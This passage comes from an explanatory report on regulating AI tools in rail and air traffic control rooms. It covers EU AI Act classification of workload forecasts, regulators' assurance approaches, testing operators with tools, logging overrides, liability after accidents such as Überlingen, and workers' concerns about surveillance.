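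A weaker duty already applies to all AI tools. Developers and employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The duty therefore requires much less than the skill an operator needs to overrule a tool.

### Whether a workload forecast is worker management

The Belgian forecast by Sobrie and colleagues uses a controller's experience, training and use of automation, and a supervisor may move trains based on it. Under Annex III of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system is high-risk if it is intended to make decisions affecting the terms of work, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

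Moving trains to another desk for an hour hardly affects the terms of anyone's employment. The European Commission excludes everyday operational decisions, such as when to take a break within a shift, as long as the total break time stays the same.

Task allocation is harder to rule out. The Commission's draft treats availability, location and required professional accreditation as neutral criteria, so checking that a controller is qualified for a desk should be harmless. It does not treat measures of past behaviour, such as response times or inferred productivity, as neutral, and how a controller uses automation is a form of behaviour. Years of experience are a borderline case because they describe competence but also tend to rise with age.

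The Commission's draft states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so the developer's defence would be weak if it argued that the tool only forecasts and the supervisor allocates. A stronger defence is that monitoring "purely and exclusively" for safety or medical reasons falls outside the category. To rely on it, Infrabel would have to keep the data out of appraisals, promotion and discipline.

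| Version of the tool | Likely classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Forecasts work at each desk from trains, delays and time of day | Not worker management |
| Also checks who is qualified for the desk | Not worker management |
| Also uses each operator's past behaviour, for a supervisor who redistributes trains | Probably high-risk, unless the safety exclusion applies |
| Gives managers the same data for appraisals | High-risk |
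| Compares operators with colleagues and shows each result only to the person concerned | Probably not high-risk |

The last row matters for the other Infrabel tool, which lets operators see how their decisions compare with their peers'. If the tool showed managers the same comparison, it would probably be high-risk.

The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not systems that profile people, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out. An individual workload forecast may therefore not qualify, even if it does only narrow or preparatory work, because European data protection law defines profiling to include predicting a person's performance at work, which is close to what such a forecast does.

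The Belgian tool is therefore probably high-risk if it uses personal behaviour and Infrabel cannot show a purely safety purpose. The guidelines are only a draft, and the courts have the final say. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk tool, according to Benefits Canada.

### What aviation and rail regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in turning the Act into rules for transport. In 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (level 2). A workload forecast would probably be level 1, while CODA, the assistant that takes over minor tasks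 from controllers, looks more like level 2.

The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which developers train a model on existing data. EASA left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, so this first proposal would not cover an adviser like the one in the simulated chemical plant. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

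In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within the conditions its developer has declared. This includes robustness tests, continued monitoring and control over changes to the system. EASA also wants a "clear and workable human role". A clearly defined role is still unworkable if it requires more checking than a person has time to do. EASA's guidance also has developers assess risks such as the loss of skills and threats to the privacy of personal data, according to slides published by ICAO.

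In the United States, the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, a non-binding plan for developing assurance methods. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Testers can examine a learned model before release and assess each new version as a change, but a learning system could start to behave differently after it has passed its tests.

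The European Union Agency for Railways does not appear to have published machine learning specifications comparable to EASA's. Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026 UK Railways* reports that the British rail regulator plans to update its guidance on existing safety regulations and risk assessment rather than create separate rules for AI. This lets a railway assess the software together with the signals and staff around it, which would have helped at Witham. But assessors used to written rules may not ask how a model behaves outside its training data.

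*Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026), from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, offers guidance on designing rail AI that supports rather than impairs people's performance and decisions. Ireland has yet to settle who will check such tools. Its railway regulator, the CRR, is preparing for a possible role in supervising rail AI, according to the regulator's *Artificial Intelligence*.

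### Testing the operator and the tool together

The number of bad decisions that affect traffic depends not only on the model's accuracy but also on how often operators catch its errors and how often they reject good advice. That number can change over months of use, even if the model stays the same.

In this invented example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, and 50 are wrong. In the first month, wary operators catch 30 of the wrong ones but also reject 40 good ones. Six months later, they trust the tool and catch only 10, but they reject 5 good ones. In a disruption, the tool gets 200 recommendations wrong, and operators catch errors and reject good advice at the same rates as before.

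| Situation | Wrong advice accepted | Good advice rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, first month | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Normal running, after six months | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Disruption, first month | 80 | 34 | 114 |
| Disruption, after six months | 160 | 4 | 164 |

In normal running, the operators and the tool make fewer mistakes together after six months, so a test limited to those conditions would make the growing trust look like a success. In the disruption, the same habits lead to 50 more mistakes than the wary operators would have made. Adding up mistakes also hides their severity, because rejecting good advice may delay a train by two minutes, while accepting bad advice could send it the wrong way.

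The first month also shows that a human check doesn't always reduce mistakes. The tool alone would have made 50 mistakes, fewer than the 60 it made with its operators. Whether the check was worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes it prevented were.

Assurance should therefore include trials with operators before launch and again several months later, in both normal and disrupted traffic. Some of the simulator trials should include plausible but wrong advice and a complete breakdown of the tool. The testers would record how many errors operators catch, how long they take to recover, and whether they can still run the traffic by hand. A control room would need to repeat at least some of these tests whenever it retrains the model or cuts staff.

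Under Article 72 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, the employer must monitor the system in use. Neither article requires a test of how well operators recover.

### Who records and reviews overrides

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to generate logs automatically, and Article 26 requires employers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for studying slow changes in behaviour, because a control room that deleted its logs after six months could not compare operators' first month with their twelfth.

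A useful log entry records what the tool recommended, when the operator saw the recommendation, what the operator did and, where time allows, why.

Reviewing only the overrides is misleading. In the example above, operators reject 70 recommendations in the first month, and 40 of those rejections are mistakes. A reviewer would conclude that the operators are the main problem. After six months, there are only 15 rejections, 5 of them mistaken, so performance seems to have improved. But the number of bad recommendations that operators accepted has doubled from 20 to 40, and the reviewer doesn't see these because they were not overridden.

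The control room should therefore also review a random sample of accepted advice. A sample of 100 would contain about two bad recommendations in the first month and four after six months, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Reviewers would need to check several hundred cases or concentrate on disruptions, where errors are more common.

Safety staff are better placed than an operator's line manager to review how the operator responds to the tool's advice. If a manager questions every rejection and no acceptances, operators learn that agreeing with the tool is safer for their careers. They then lose much of their practical authority to reject advice, even though they formally keep it. The developer also needs the review results, preferably without names, because operators may reject advice for reasons that the model has no data on.

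### Liability for following or rejecting advice

The AI Act sets duties and fines but does not specify who must compensate victims. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make compensation claims over harm from AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A new EU product liability directive covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable under it for death, injury or property damage from a defective product even if nobody proves negligence. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a train company whose only loss was the cost of delays.

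Operators are in a more awkward position because following bad advice and rejecting good advice both look careless in hindsight, even when they had ten seconds to decide. An investigator can ask why they did not check the bad advice, or see from the log that the tool they overruled was right. European aviation law offers some protection through the principle of "just culture", under which staff should not face punishment for decisions that match their training and experience. The principle does not protect gross negligence or deliberate violations.

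A 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows what can happen when the rules don't make clear which advice takes priority. The collision-avoidance system on a Russian passenger jet issued an instruction to climb, while a controller in Zurich told the crew to descend. The crew followed the controller. A cargo jet was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the rules on such conflicts were inconsistent, and that the air traffic control company had long tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. A Swiss court later convicted four of the company's managers.

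The collision-avoidance system used no machine learning, but a trained model can create the same conflict. Aviation now has a rule that pilots follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise. Most advice from a trained model is too uncertain for such a rule, but an employer can still put in writing when operators must follow a tool, when they may ignore it, and who is responsible for the result if there was no time to check. Holding the operator solely responsible is hard to justify if the employer chose a workload that made checking impossible.

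### Workload data as protection and as surveillance

The case for collecting workload data is strong. A supervisor who doesn't know that someone is overloaded, or has too little to do on a night shift, cannot help them. Records over several months could also support a demand for more staff or shorter night shifts.

The same records can show who works slowly, takes long pauses or disagrees with the software. They are a poor basis for judging any of this, because they leave out watching and thinking. A signaller who rightly leaves automatic route setting alone will log less work than a colleague who intervenes needlessly. If managers reward logged activity, operators have a reason to intervene more often.

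Removing names gives operators little protection in a control room, because usually one person works at each desk and the roster shows who it was. Access rules protect operators better. For example, supervisors could see the current forecast while only safety staff could see individual histories.

Tools that monitor operators' bodies may face stricter rules. The Act's ban on emotion recognition is its only prohibition that explicitly concerns the workplace, according to the digital rights organisation CDT (2025). The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, so a camera that warns of drowsiness may be legal. But the European Commission warns that systems measuring fatigue, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk if employers use them to evaluate performance. Data protection law also applies. Proposed changes to that law were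 still under negotiation when the July amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Unions have mostly asked for a say in how employers use such systems. In 2022, the European Trade Union Confederation called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work that would keep people in control and strengthen unions' rights to information and consultation. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft bill in 2024 that would make employers consult unions about high-risk AI and give workers a right to human review of its decisions. The American controllers' union had no say in the design of SMART.

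Consulting operators is useful because they know what is missing from the logs, though employers may see it as a source of delay, especially if a tool could prevent overload now. Operators can also make the data less reliable if they fear how managers will use it, for instance by avoiding actions that count against them. A reasonable agreement would let employers use the data for relief, rosters and safety research but not for discipline or individual targets. Operators are more likely to trust the agreement if their union can check who has looked at the records.
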